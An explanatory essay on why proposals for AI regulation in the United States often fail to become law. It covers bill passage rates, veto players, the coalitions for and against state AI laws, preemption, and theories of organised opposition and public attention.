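# Whether calls for stronger AI regulation become law when political coalitions oppose them

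## What it takes for a call for AI regulation to become law

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means binding rules on the companies that build AI systems or on the people and organisations that use them. Some proposed rules would require companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, while others would require safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. The European Union adopted the broadest set, the AI Act, in 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Canada's AI and Data Act failed in a House of Commons committee. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but its states have filled part of the gap. State legislators now introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year, and roughly one in nine becomes law.

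A bill's failure is weak evidence about its quality. Legislatures never vote on most bills of every kind, for reasons that include full calendars, hostile committee chairs, governors with other priorities, and organised opponents. To tell which reason applies, one needs to know what people asked for, what they got, and where in the process the request stopped.

### Pressure and its outcomes

Pressure for regulation can come from public opinion, advocacy groups, experts who warn of a danger, and companies that ask for rules on their own industry. In *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, Mitchell (2026) reported a poll in which more than 80% of likely voters supported government guardrails on AI, while 10% preferred to let companies innovate without restrictions. She also reported that the Alliance for a Better Future, a new child-safety group, held 15 meetings on Capitol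 Hill within two weeks of its launch. Requests from companies are harder to interpret, because a company may want a rule and also want to write it. In *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance that covers North Carolina, one participant described industry as "begging for guardrails", while another warned that the large model providers have "enormous influence" and "their own interests".

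A call for AI regulation can have five outcomes. First, a legislature may enact the rule as asked. Narrow bans on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) probably come closest to this. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 67 new state deepfake laws that year. Second, the legislature may enact a weaker version. Texas legislators removed many of the duties on private companies from the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act before passing it in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Third, a government may settle for a voluntary commitment, which is a promise or official scheme that nobody is legally required to follow. Britain was near this position in early 2025, when it had an AI Security Institute that studied risks but no AI statute. Fourth, legislators may delay, as Colorado's did when they passed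 a broad law against discrimination by automated decision systems in 2024 and then postponed its effective date to June 2026. Fifth, legislators or a governor may reject the proposal, as Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia did when he vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's in 2025.

The right label for an outcome can change over time. Colorado's law looked like a success in 2024 and a delay in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that legislators cut the law's scope significantly in 2026, so it now belongs with the weakened laws. The label also depends on what a group campaigned for. In 2026, Connecticut legislators protected whistleblowers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general AI models, but did not adopt the risk assessments and incident reports that California and New York require. A group that campaigned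 only for whistleblower protections would consider that a success, but one that wanted all of New York's requirements would not.

### Where a bill can stop

A new law needs the consent of every veto player, political scientists' term for a person or body that must agree before the law can change. If any of them refuses or does nothing, the law does not change.

In a state legislature the first of these is usually a committee, which can hold hearings, amend the bill, send it on, or take no action. A bill can stall even after committees approve it. North Carolina's Regulatory Reform committee approved House Bill 934 on April 29, 2025, and the Judiciary 3 committee approved a revised text on May 6. The bill then went to the Election Law committee. Legislators never voted it down, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* reports that it remains in that committee. One participant in that study thought legislators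 would probably not act to create a state AI council, and spoke of the need for an executive order.

A bill that leaves committee needs time on the floor, which the chamber's leaders control, and then a majority. In every state except Nebraska, which has a single chamber, the second chamber then repeats the sequence, and the two must agree on one text. California adds a fiscal stage. After a bill clears its first chamber, TensorFeed (2026) lists the remaining steps as policy committees, an appropriations "suspense file" (where a committee holds costly bills and decides on them in a batch), another floor vote and the governor. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) counts ten major revisions to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, before the governor vetoed it in 2024.

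Different factors seem to determine whether an AI bill gets past committee and whether it becomes law. In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues modelled the progress of 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 in two steps, first to a floor vote and then to enactment. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while alignment across the parties mattered most for enactment. These findings are associations, and leaders may well send a bill to a specialist committee because it is already contentious, in which case the referral partly reflects existing opposition.

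Congress has the same stages, plus the Senate filibuster. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 41 senators can block a bill that a majority supports. Neither party usually holds 60 seats, so an ordinary bill needs votes from both. The House and Senate must then pass the same text. If the president vetoes it, it becomes law only if two thirds of each chamber vote to override.

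Few AI bills get far in Congress. *From Proposals to Enactment* (Khan, Rushdi and Akengin), a study at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, traced 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025. It classed 89 as stalled in committee and found no action after introduction on another 26. Thirteen reached a chamber's calendar and went no further, and 14 expired. Congress passed three, none of them on AI safety. Every pending bill lapses when a two-year Congress ends, so opponents can block a bill by prolonging the dispute over it. In July 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) counted 33 shared working days left for the two chambers that year, with disputes over AI unresolved both between and within the parties.

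### Courts and preemption

After a governor signs a bill, its opponents can still sue. They may argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily (a limit called the dormant Commerce Clause), that it violates the First Amendment by restricting speech, or that a federal law displaces it. *Preemption Explained*, for which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) assembled appellate lawyers, covers all three grounds. The threat of a lawsuit can matter before anyone files one. One participant in the North Carolina study named litigation among "the two big challenges" for AI.

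Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. If the two directly conflict, federal law prevails even without an explicit preemption clause. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all, even if the federal rule is lenient. Under floor preemption, federal law overrides weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force.

Suppose Congress required developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, while one state already required a report in 3 days and another in 30. A broad preemption clause would void both state rules, while floor preemption would void only the 30-day rule. For people who want strict duties, a weak federal act with a broad clause could therefore be worse than no act, and a call for "a national standard" is hard to interpret unless the speaker says which kind of preemption it would include. Broadband Breakfast's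 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 2026, began with a broad clause and that one of its authors proposed in November to turn it into a floor.

### The two coalitions

Two loose coalitions fight over AI law in the United States. Each is a group of organisations, officials and experts who share policy aims and act together to get laws passed or to block them.

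One coalition wants binding safety duties. It includes AI safety researchers and lawyers, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and Democratic state legislators such as Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, who sponsored their states' frontier safety laws. It also includes many conservatives whose main concern is children, including the American Principles Project and Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn.

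The other wants light rules that are the same everywhere. Its members include the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Andreessen Horowitz, the startup group Engine, and the Trump administration. Two newer campaign groups, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action, also belong to it. Build American AI is the advocacy arm of the political fund Leading the Future, and former White House AI adviser David Sacks backs Innovation Council Action.

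Supporters of binding duties start from premises that a careful critic of central regulation also accepts. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) grants that anyone can copy AI software without limit, so one harmful use can spread fast; that researchers do not fully understand how the systems work or how to control them; and that a free society has a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse. Supporters further argue that good intentions are not enough, because a company that spends on safety cannot be sure that others will.

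*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models regulation as a game. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard with strict penalties, a developer builds a general model with some level of safety and performance, and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use. A weak standard imposed only on the specialist can reduce safety. Suitable standards on both firms can raise safety and performance above their levels without regulation, because each firm can rely on the other's effort in a way that a revocable promise would not allow. The model is theoretical and uses no data from real firms. It supports well-placed duties rather than duties in general, and it is evidence against the common compromise of regulating only the businesses that use AI.

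Ball objects more to the regulator than to the aim. Laws usually identify frontier models by a fixed threshold, such as the computing power used in training, but the frontier moves. A threshold that covers three giants today will cover small firms in a few years, and some thresholds missed the "reasoning" models of 2024 and 2025, which were plainly at the frontier. He also argues against a central agency on grounds of political economy, where the usual worry is rent-seeking, or effort spent on winning favourable rules instead of making better products. If an agency decides who may release a model, the largest firms have a strong incentive to shape its standards around their own practices, which harms newcomers and anyone who would have benefited from a useful product sooner. Ball would have government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers who opt in, and certified developers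 would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by customers.

That remedy may have the same problem. A California bill, SB 813, also offered liability protection to companies that met a standard. According to the host's summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz objected that qualifying could cost so much that only the biggest companies could take part.

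Opponents of state AI laws also argue that rules should be uniform across the country. Andreessen Horowitz argues in *Who Regulates AI* that a state which regulates how developers build models is in effect deciding for the whole country, so Congress should govern model development and states should govern how people use AI. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes startups' complaint that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. At a December 2026 panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), CCIA's president Matt Schruers gave the example of laws that require a website to verify ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. CCIA's economist estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The examples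 of conflicting laws are better evidence than this estimate, because nearly all of the savings are tax revenue that he attributes to faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions.

Much depends on whether industry objects to the differences between state laws or to their strictness. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers said at the panel. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center in effect responded by proposing a federal law that matches the strongest state protections and leaves courts to resolve any direct conflicts. A company that objects only to inconsistency should find much to like in that proposal.

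The coalitions for and against stronger AI regulation don't follow party lines. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed broad preemption and promised to reintroduce a bill with published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte, who had supported a ban on most state AI laws, and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who had wanted more oversight, wrote a joint bill. He accepted substantive federal duties, and she accepted broad preemption. A lawyer on the safety side, writing for LawAI, called the bill a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". According to Brennen's figures, about 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted some AI law in 2026 by July, compared with 69% of states under full Democratic control.

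Coalition members also change their positions, so a description of who supports or opposes regulation stays accurate for about a year. In 2023, when AI safety was a priority for many governments, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The federal government later began actively opposing state rules on frontier AI. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported.

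### How often AI bills pass

Of the 150 federal AI bills that Khan, Rushdi and Akengin counted, three passed, an enactment rate of 2%. The best-known federal figure, 4.23%, is their share of bills that reached what they call a terminal outcome, which includes bills that Congress declined. Their counts give a lower share, 2.7%, because only one bill was declined in addition to the three that passed. The 4.23% probably comes from a different selection of the data.

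Three of the 150 AI bills became law, a rate of 2%, but Congress enacts few bills of any kind. Rogers (2025) counts 19,316 measures introduced in the previous Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Passing Legislation At Historically Low Clip* reports that 274 became law, or 1.4%. TribLive reported that the current Congress had enacted 79 of 14,273 measures in its first fourteen and a half months. Khan and colleagues, using their own measure, find a lower rate for AI bills (4.23%) than for all bills (6.25%). With only three successes, the underlying rate for AI bills could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%, and some of the 150 bills were still pending when the count ended. There is therefore no clear sign that Congress treats AI bills worse than others. Raw counts also miss provisions that legislators fold into larger packages, and they give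 a law renaming a building the same weight as a major statute. *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*, from UVA Today, puts the number of such provisions in the hundreds for the previous Congress.

Several organizations with different interests have counted state AI bills. They include CCIA, which lobbies against many of the bills, the Transparency Coalition (2025), which lobbies for them, and MultiState, which tracks legislation for paying clients. PYMNTS reported round numbers from an official of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves the legislatures. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counts only bills that could affect private companies, and its 20 successes include nine that still awaited a governor's decision. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026) and FiscalNote's *2025 State Sessions Recap* (2025) cover bills on all subjects in every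 state.

| Count | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills, 2025: CCIA, in Broadband Breakfast | 1,134 | 131 | 11.6% |
| AI bills, 2025: MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| AI bills, 2025: legislatures' official, in PYMNTS | about 1,000 | about 100 | about 10% |
| AI bills, to October 2025: Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73 | about 12% |
| AI bills that affect industry, 2025: Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
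| All subjects, 2025: FiscalNote | 135,500 | nearly 29,000 | about 21% |
| All subjects, to August 2026: van Erven (sum of state figures) | about 122,600 | about 19,800 | about 16% |

Estimates of how often AI bills become law agree closely, even when they come from opposed lobbies. The comparison rate for all state bills is less reliable. FiscalNote's 2025 report counted more than 3,200 enactments in Texas, but a year later FiscalNote counted 1,206 for the same session, so the earlier total probably included resolutions and other items that are not laws. The 16% figure looks like the better comparison, and it is close to MultiState's statement that less than 15% of state bills become law on average.

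A rate of 11 or 12% is modestly below 16%, and part of the gap comes from how bills are counted. Most states let bills carry over into a second year, but the AI counts for 2025 stop after the first. In Kansas, 129 of the 707 bills of 2025 had become law by the end of that year's session, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Summary of Legislation 2025* (2025), and 172 had a year later, according to van Erven. MultiState also counts New York's paired bills twice when legislators introduce them but once when they become law. Enactment rates also vary widely by state. New York, one of the busiest states on AI, enacts 8.9% of its bills across all subjects. AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later* found that New York considered 76 bills in the five most common AI areas in 2025 and passed few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter.

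The larger differences in passage rates are between kinds of AI bill. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, sorted 386 state bills by theme. Of the bills on responsible governance, which they consider mostly routine institution-building, 38.6% passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. A Colorado legislator described a similar divide in ordinary legislation, telling FiscalNote that about 60% of his state's bills each year are clean-up measures and that the hundred or so substantive bills are more likely to fail.

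Only 28 of the 144 state AI laws from 2025 that MultiState counted put duties on the private sector, and most of those apply to one industry or use, such as health insurers or companion chatbots. Gluck and colleagues report that 295 of the AI bills on the legislatures' own list would have imposed duties on industry. Dividing 28 by 295 gives a success rate of roughly 9%, though the two trackers define their terms differently. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) attributes the small share of enacted bills to disagreement among legislators and pushback from industry. Both would lower the enactment rate, so the rate alone cannot distinguish between them.

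## The view that organised opposition usually keeps the status quo

The first of four views about why most AI proposals fail is that organised opponents usually preserve the status quo, meaning the existing law. On this view, opponents find it easier to organise than the people a law would help. They also need only one veto player, such as a committee chair or governor, to refuse consent, while supporters need every veto player to agree. Disagreement among legislators and pushback from industry often work together, because a lobby that cannot turn a majority against a bill may still persuade one veto player to block it.

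### Why opponents organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson described the collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people and would cost five companies $100 million each. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million. Each citizen would get her $10 whether or not she campaigned for the rule, and her own donation would make almost no difference to whether it passed. She has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. But a company that can cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points saves an expected $10 million, so it has a good reason to spend $5 million on lobbyists.

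*Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, Melnick's 1998 essay on American environmental law, quotes a version of this argument about clean air, in which millions of people each have a small stake while the costs of regulation fall on a few companies that already have trade associations. Some political economists concluded that an environmental law could pass only if it also indirectly benefited an organised interest, for example by raising its competitors' costs.

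The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the idea to policies of every kind. He classified changes in policy by whether they concentrate or disperse costs and benefits, so the classification depends on who gains or loses compared with the present law (Gustavsson, 1980, *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*). The table below takes its general examples from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* and adds a comparable AI policy to each.

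| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's term | General example | Comparable AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Telecommunications | Making AI companies pay publishers for training data |
| Concentrated | Dispersed | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes | Safety duties on frontier developers |
| Dispersed | Concentrated | Client politics | River and harbour projects | Tax breaks for data centres |
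| Dispersed | Dispersed | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | AI lessons in public schools |

Safety duties on frontier developers have the least favourable mix of costs and benefits, because a few firms pay now while the public benefits by avoiding harms. Leicht (2024) wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that attempts to regulate future technologies "frontload costs and delay benefits". Reporting duties and paperwork begin at once, but a law aimed at future risks is unlikely to noticeably improve anyone's life in the near term. Even if the law prevents a cyberattack, voters cannot tell that one would otherwise have happened.

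On this view, deepfake bans are easier to pass because they mainly burden people who make abusive or deceptive images, and those people have no trade association to oppose the bans. This may partly explain why states have passed so many.

Frontier rules do not fit their place in the table perfectly, because the opposition is wider than the few firms that would pay first. Leicht counts academics who favour open-source software and companies outside the leading group among the critics of SB 1047, the California safety bill. Some of them may have expected to pay later, given the problem with fixed computing thresholds that Ball describes. Leicht noted that these critics largely kept up their opposition even after the bill's supporters made substantial concessions. He expected them to be more effective next time, because they would already know each other and which arguments to use. Some of the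 work of organising only has to be done once, so a failed bill can leave its opponents stronger. But that advantage did not stop California from enacting a frontier safety law the year after SB 1047 failed.

### Why one refusal can be enough

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, developed the general theory of veto players. He argued that policy becomes harder to change as veto players grow in number, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of each collective player, such as a party or a chamber, agree more closely among themselves. Internal agreement makes change harder because it leaves a chamber with fewer possible majorities.

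Suppose the strictness of AI regulation is measured from 0 (no rules) to 10, and the present law stands at 2. A committee chair would prefer 3, the Senate 5 and the governor 8, and each accepts any change that brings the law closer to their own preference. The chair will accept nothing above 4, because 4 is as far from 3 as the present law is. The Senate will accept anything up to 8, and the governor anything up to 10. Only outcomes between 2 and 4 are acceptable to all three, so a demand for 7 fails even though the Senate and the governor prefer it to the present law.

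If a House that prefers 1 joins the other three players, it will accept only laws between 0 and 2. The other three want to move in the opposite direction, so nothing can pass, not even the small step to 3.

In the version with three players, only the chair's position limits the result. To pass a law at 7, campaigners would have to move the chair from 3 to at least 4.5. They would gain nothing by moving the governor from 8 to 10 or by winning over a fourth player at 6. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls a player like this fourth one "absorbed", because its position lies between those of existing players and so adds no constraint. A campaign can therefore gain enthusiastic allies for years without becoming more likely to succeed.

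It also matters who writes the bill. A take-it-or-leave-it offer from the governor would result in 4, while one from the chair would result in 3. Tsebelis points out that in the American system Congress usually makes the offer and the president can only accept or refuse it, so presidents have less influence over legislation than their prominence suggests.

A deadlock can end without anyone changing their mind. Suppose new AI systems create dangers that the old law does not cover, so that its effective strictness falls from 2 to 0. The House, which prefers 1, will now accept anything up to 2, as will everyone else. But the new law would at most restore the old level of protection.

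Opponents benefit from every additional veto player. If five players each have an independent 80% chance of approving a bill, it becomes law about 33% of the time. A lobby that cuts one player's chance of approval to 40% reduces the bill's chance to about 16%. To make up the loss, supporters would have to raise the other four from 80% to about 95%. Real veto players are not independent, since they belong to parties and read the same polls, but turning one of them against a bill is usually still easier than winning over all the rest.

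Tsebelis cites the European Union as evidence. Until 1987, each government in the Council of Ministers in effect held a veto. The Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting, which let a large majority of governments act without the rest. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The case fits the theory well, but the governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably already wanted a single market, which could explain some of the legislation.

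Tsebelis's American examples are closer to the AI case. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when the parties shared power as when one party held the presidency and both chambers. This seems to conflict with Tsebelis's theory that distance between veto players prevents change. Tsebelis replies that the filibuster gives the minority party a veto even when the other party controls all three.

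Tsebelis also uses the theory to explain why President Clinton's large health plan failed in the 1990s while smaller changes later passed. The status quo lay between the positions of the president, the House and the Senate, which ruled out large changes. Small ones could still pass because different majorities could form within each chamber. On that reasoning, determined opponents are more likely to narrow an AI bill than to defeat it, as happened in Texas. Tsebelis adds that a system that resists change is neither good nor bad in itself, since people who like the current law will welcome that resistance.

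### Why people who would gain may vote no

The example of the committee chair and the governor assumes that everyone knows what they want. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that a majority can reject a reform that would benefit it when some people cannot tell in advance whether they will gain or lose.

In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 40 know that a proposed reform will benefit them. Of the other 60, 20 will gain and 40 will lose. Everyone knows these totals, but none of the 60 knows which group they will be in. Each gain or loss is worth $100, so each uncertain voter has a one-in-three chance of gaining $100 and a two-in-three chance of losing it, for an expected loss of about $33. All 60 vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40, even though no voter is irrational or unusually cautious. Had it passed, 60 voters would have gained, and the group as a whole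 would have been $2,000 better off.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform they will regret. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second case, scaled to dollars, ten of 100 voters know they will gain. The other 90 do not know whether they will be among the 20 who gain $30 or the 70 who lose $6.70, so each expects to gain about $1.50. All 100 vote yes, although 70 will end up worse off.

After the bad reform passes, the 70 losers discover who they are and can repeal it. But after voters reject the good reform, they learn nothing and have no reason to decide differently next time. Over repeated votes, bad reforms therefore tend to be repealed while good ones stay rejected, which produces the bias towards the status quo.

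Fernandez and Rodrik developed the model to explain trade policy. In South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened the economy to trade despite opposition from business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. A comment on their article, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), used the same trade model to argue that the bias could instead favour reform. Once a reform is in place, people move into the activities it rewards. They may then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start had they known how it would affect them. A law may therefore gain supporters if it survives its first years.

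The theory could help explain why AI safety bills attract opponents who might not lose from them. A startup that builds on a large developer's model might benefit if the law made that model more reliable, or suffer if the developer passed on the cost of complying. A startup that thinks it is more likely to suffer will oppose the bill, even if most startups would benefit. The broad opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the companies judged their interests correctly.

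American federalism weakens the mechanism somewhat. When California adopts a rule, companies and legislators in Ohio can see who gains and who loses without Ohio adopting it. A federal ban on state AI laws would remove that source of information.

### Waiting for the other side to pay

Legislation can stall even when everyone agrees that the law must change. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, studied governments that let large deficits and high inflation continue for years, although all the main parties could see that taxes would have to rise eventually. They described the delay as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first and bear most of the cost.

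Suppose ending the deficit costs 10 units, of which the side that concedes pays 8 and the other pays 2. Each side then saves 6 if its rival concedes first. If another month of inflation costs each side 1, a side should keep waiting as long as it thinks the chance of its rival conceding within the month is above one in six. If the shares were 6 and 4, a side would save only 2, and the chance would have to be above one in two. Delays are therefore longer when the cost is split more unequally.

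The delay ends because each side learns about the other. Each knows how much inflation hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts its rival. With each month that passes, a quick surrender by the rival looks less likely, until one side decides that conceding is better than waiting. It may then accept terms that it refused earlier. In the working-paper version, Alesina and Drazen (1989) note that the French programme that succeeded in 1926 closely resembled one from 1924, and that Israel's government had previously rejected many parts of its successful 1985 plan. In France, the balance of power had changed by 1926 because the right had consolidated its position.

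The dispute over a national AI law is similar. A deal would require companies to accept federal duties and safety groups to give up state laws. Each side can hope for better terms after the next election or after a few more states pass laws.

The comparison works only if delay hurts both sides. A company that complains about a dozen sets of state obligations is hurt by every year without a national law, if its complaint is accurate. A developer that faces few rules is hardly hurt by delay and can wait indefinitely. The model therefore fits the fight over preemption better than the earlier fight over whether to regulate at all. It also gives a reason not to treat a long deadlock as a victory for the opponents, because in a war of attrition someone eventually concedes, whereas the House that prefers 1 in the earlier example never has a reason to concede.

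### Corporate influence on AI policy

These theories explain why companies have an advantage but explain little about how they use it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, the University of Edinburgh and partner institutions, catalogues 27 patterns of corporate influence. These include lobbying, private meetings, political donations (now including the AI industry's super PACs), and officials taking jobs with companies they used to oversee. Companies also fund research, run campaigns aimed at the public, and evade existing laws.

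The researchers looked for these patterns in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Of the articles, 25 came from a private forum where researchers shared news, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none of the patterns. The most common argument against rules was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%.

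News coverage can establish that companies use a tactic and which arguments they make in public, but it is a poor guide to how often they use the tactic. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the forum articles but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. Much of that gap probably arose because the forum's members had deliberately gathered articles about corporate capture. Companies may also lobby often even though few Reuters stories mention it, because reporters do not attend most lobbying meetings.

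Classifying the articles also took considerable judgement. Two researchers read each one. At first they chose identical labels for 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. One label, "playing victim", covers public complaints about unfair rules, so it could apply to a company with a sound objection to a badly drafted bill as easily as to one acting in bad faith.

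The researchers acknowledge that their study cannot show whether any of this changed the law, because they did not compare the tactics with what happened to particular bills. A comment in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* also says that the findings do not establish a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, though it adds that one "seems to hint at" the other.

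To measure the effect of organised opposition, researchers would need to follow a set of proposals from the start, record who lobbied on each side and compare the results, as Frank Baumgartner and colleagues did for lobbying in Washington. Even then, a simple comparison could make effective lobbying look useless, because companies probably spend the most fighting the bills most likely to pass.

### Laws that passed against industry

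The main objection to this view is that the United States has many consumer and environmental laws that industry did not want. Melnick describes how environmental statutes forced companies to spend enormous sums on pollution control. Studies found that the Environmental Protection Agency remained adversarial towards the companies it regulated, and that its rules grew stricter over time. Groups campaigned for these laws, although Olson's reasoning alone implies that such groups would hardly exist.

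Some economists reply that companies were secretly on both sides. In 1977, for example, environmentalists and eastern producers of dirty coal together won a requirement that all new coal plants install scrubbers, which clean their smoke. The plants then had less reason to buy cleaner coal from western states. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that benefit when shops cannot sell alcohol on Sundays.

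Melnick accepts that these alliances exist but thinks the bootleggers are usually the junior partners. The eastern coal producers could not have won without the environmentalists. American makers of ozone-depleting chemicals were slow to support the treaty against them, and Congress later taxed away their windfall profits. A company's gain from a law does not show that the company caused the law to pass.

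Defenders of the view have a better reply in Wilson's account. He called the politics of concentrated costs and dispersed benefits "entrepreneurial" because someone has to act for a public that will not organise itself. The standard example is the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer instead of trying to organise millions of consumers. The press spread the labels, and challengers used them at elections. After he had shown several times that this worked, the threat alone was often enough. Environmental groups copied the method by naming the legislators with the worst records the "Dirty Dozen".

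These groups also found ways around free-riding. Foundations paid for some of the early work, and environmental statutes let them recover legal fees when they sued. Many members gave small sums because they believed in the cause, which Olson's narrowly self-interested citizen would not have done. A few committed people and donors supplied most of the work and money for organising, and the wider public only had to be ready to vote.

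On this reading, laws pass against organised industry only when an entrepreneur takes up the cause, and even skilled entrepreneurs fail more often than they succeed. Congress considered amendments to the Clean Air Act in almost every session of the 1980s but did not pass them until 1990. Melnick recalls the political scientist Marver Bernstein's 1955 argument that even after a regulatory law passes, public attention soon fades and leaves the agency alone with the industry it regulates. The reformers of the 1970s knew this argument, and their laws set strict deadlines and gave citizens the right to sue.

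AI safety is a harder cause for a policy entrepreneur to promote than clean air was. Melnick notes that a credible promise of widespread benefits is the easiest way to rouse an inattentive public, and people could see smog. Campaigners for frontier AI rules mostly have to describe events that have not happened yet, although campaigners for children's safety online can point to particular families.

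No result could count against Wilson's theory if observers can always find an entrepreneur after a law passes and cite the lack of one when a bill fails. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test theories of capture that he thought misguided. DeLong explains in his review, *Models of Regulation*, that the resulting book covers nine regulatory programmes. These case studies do not remove the problem, because all nine programmes already existed and so cannot show how often an entrepreneur tries and fails.

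California's governor vetoed Scott Wiener's SB 1047, then signed Wiener's frontier safety law a year later. Wiener championed both bills, so his involvement cannot explain why only the second became law.

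## The view that public attention can overcome organised opposition

On the second view, organised opponents are strong mainly because few people are paying attention, so supporters of a law can win by making more people care about it. In the earlier example, the committee chair blocked a law at 7. If voters in the chair's district began to care about AI, the chair might act like someone who preferred 5 instead of 3. The chair would then accept the law, even though the same people would still hold vetoes.

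### Widening the conflict

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic version of this argument. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), he wrote that if Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, the fight changes no matter what Harry does. Whoever is winning would like to keep Harry out, and whoever is losing has a reason to call him in. Notes on his later book, *The Semisovereign People*, give the example of a street fight in which the weaker fighter appeals to the crowd.

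On this view, political pressure begins when people who have lost a private dispute ask the government for help. Suppose a mother complains to a chatbot company about what its product told her son, and the company ignores her. If she then testifies at a legislative hearing, the company has to deal with legislators, reporters and other parents, and its advantage over her shrinks.

Schattschneider also thought that slow and complicated procedures help widen a conflict, because each delay gives campaigners another chance to agitate. This complicates the veto player argument, because a second chamber adds a veto but also another round of hearings at which supporters can find allies. The extra stages probably help only supporters who already have some access to an audience.

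He saw a different danger in larger conflicts, which can draw the public's attention away from smaller ones. "What they want more becomes the enemy of what they want less," he wrote. A campaign for AI rules can therefore fail even if its opponents do nothing, because voters are more worried about prices or a war.

### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper applied a similar idea to business lobbying in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares the politics of corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He concluded that managers usually got the rules they wanted, and that they did so through their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators more than through campaign donations. In the closing chapter, he wrote that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much weight people give an issue, whichever side they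 favour.

Few voters follow the law on company takeovers, so legislators gain little by studying it and tend to rely on managers, who know it well. *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of the book, describes how parties and legislative committees take an interest when such an issue becomes prominent, as accounting firms' conflicts of interest did after the energy company Enron collapsed. Business journalists also find the technical details worth learning. Legislators then have other sources of information and a reason to use them.

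Much of AI law, including its computing thresholds, is technical enough for quiet politics. Companies also have more access to officials. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post, industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society groups did. This figure measures access and does not show how much influence the meetings had.

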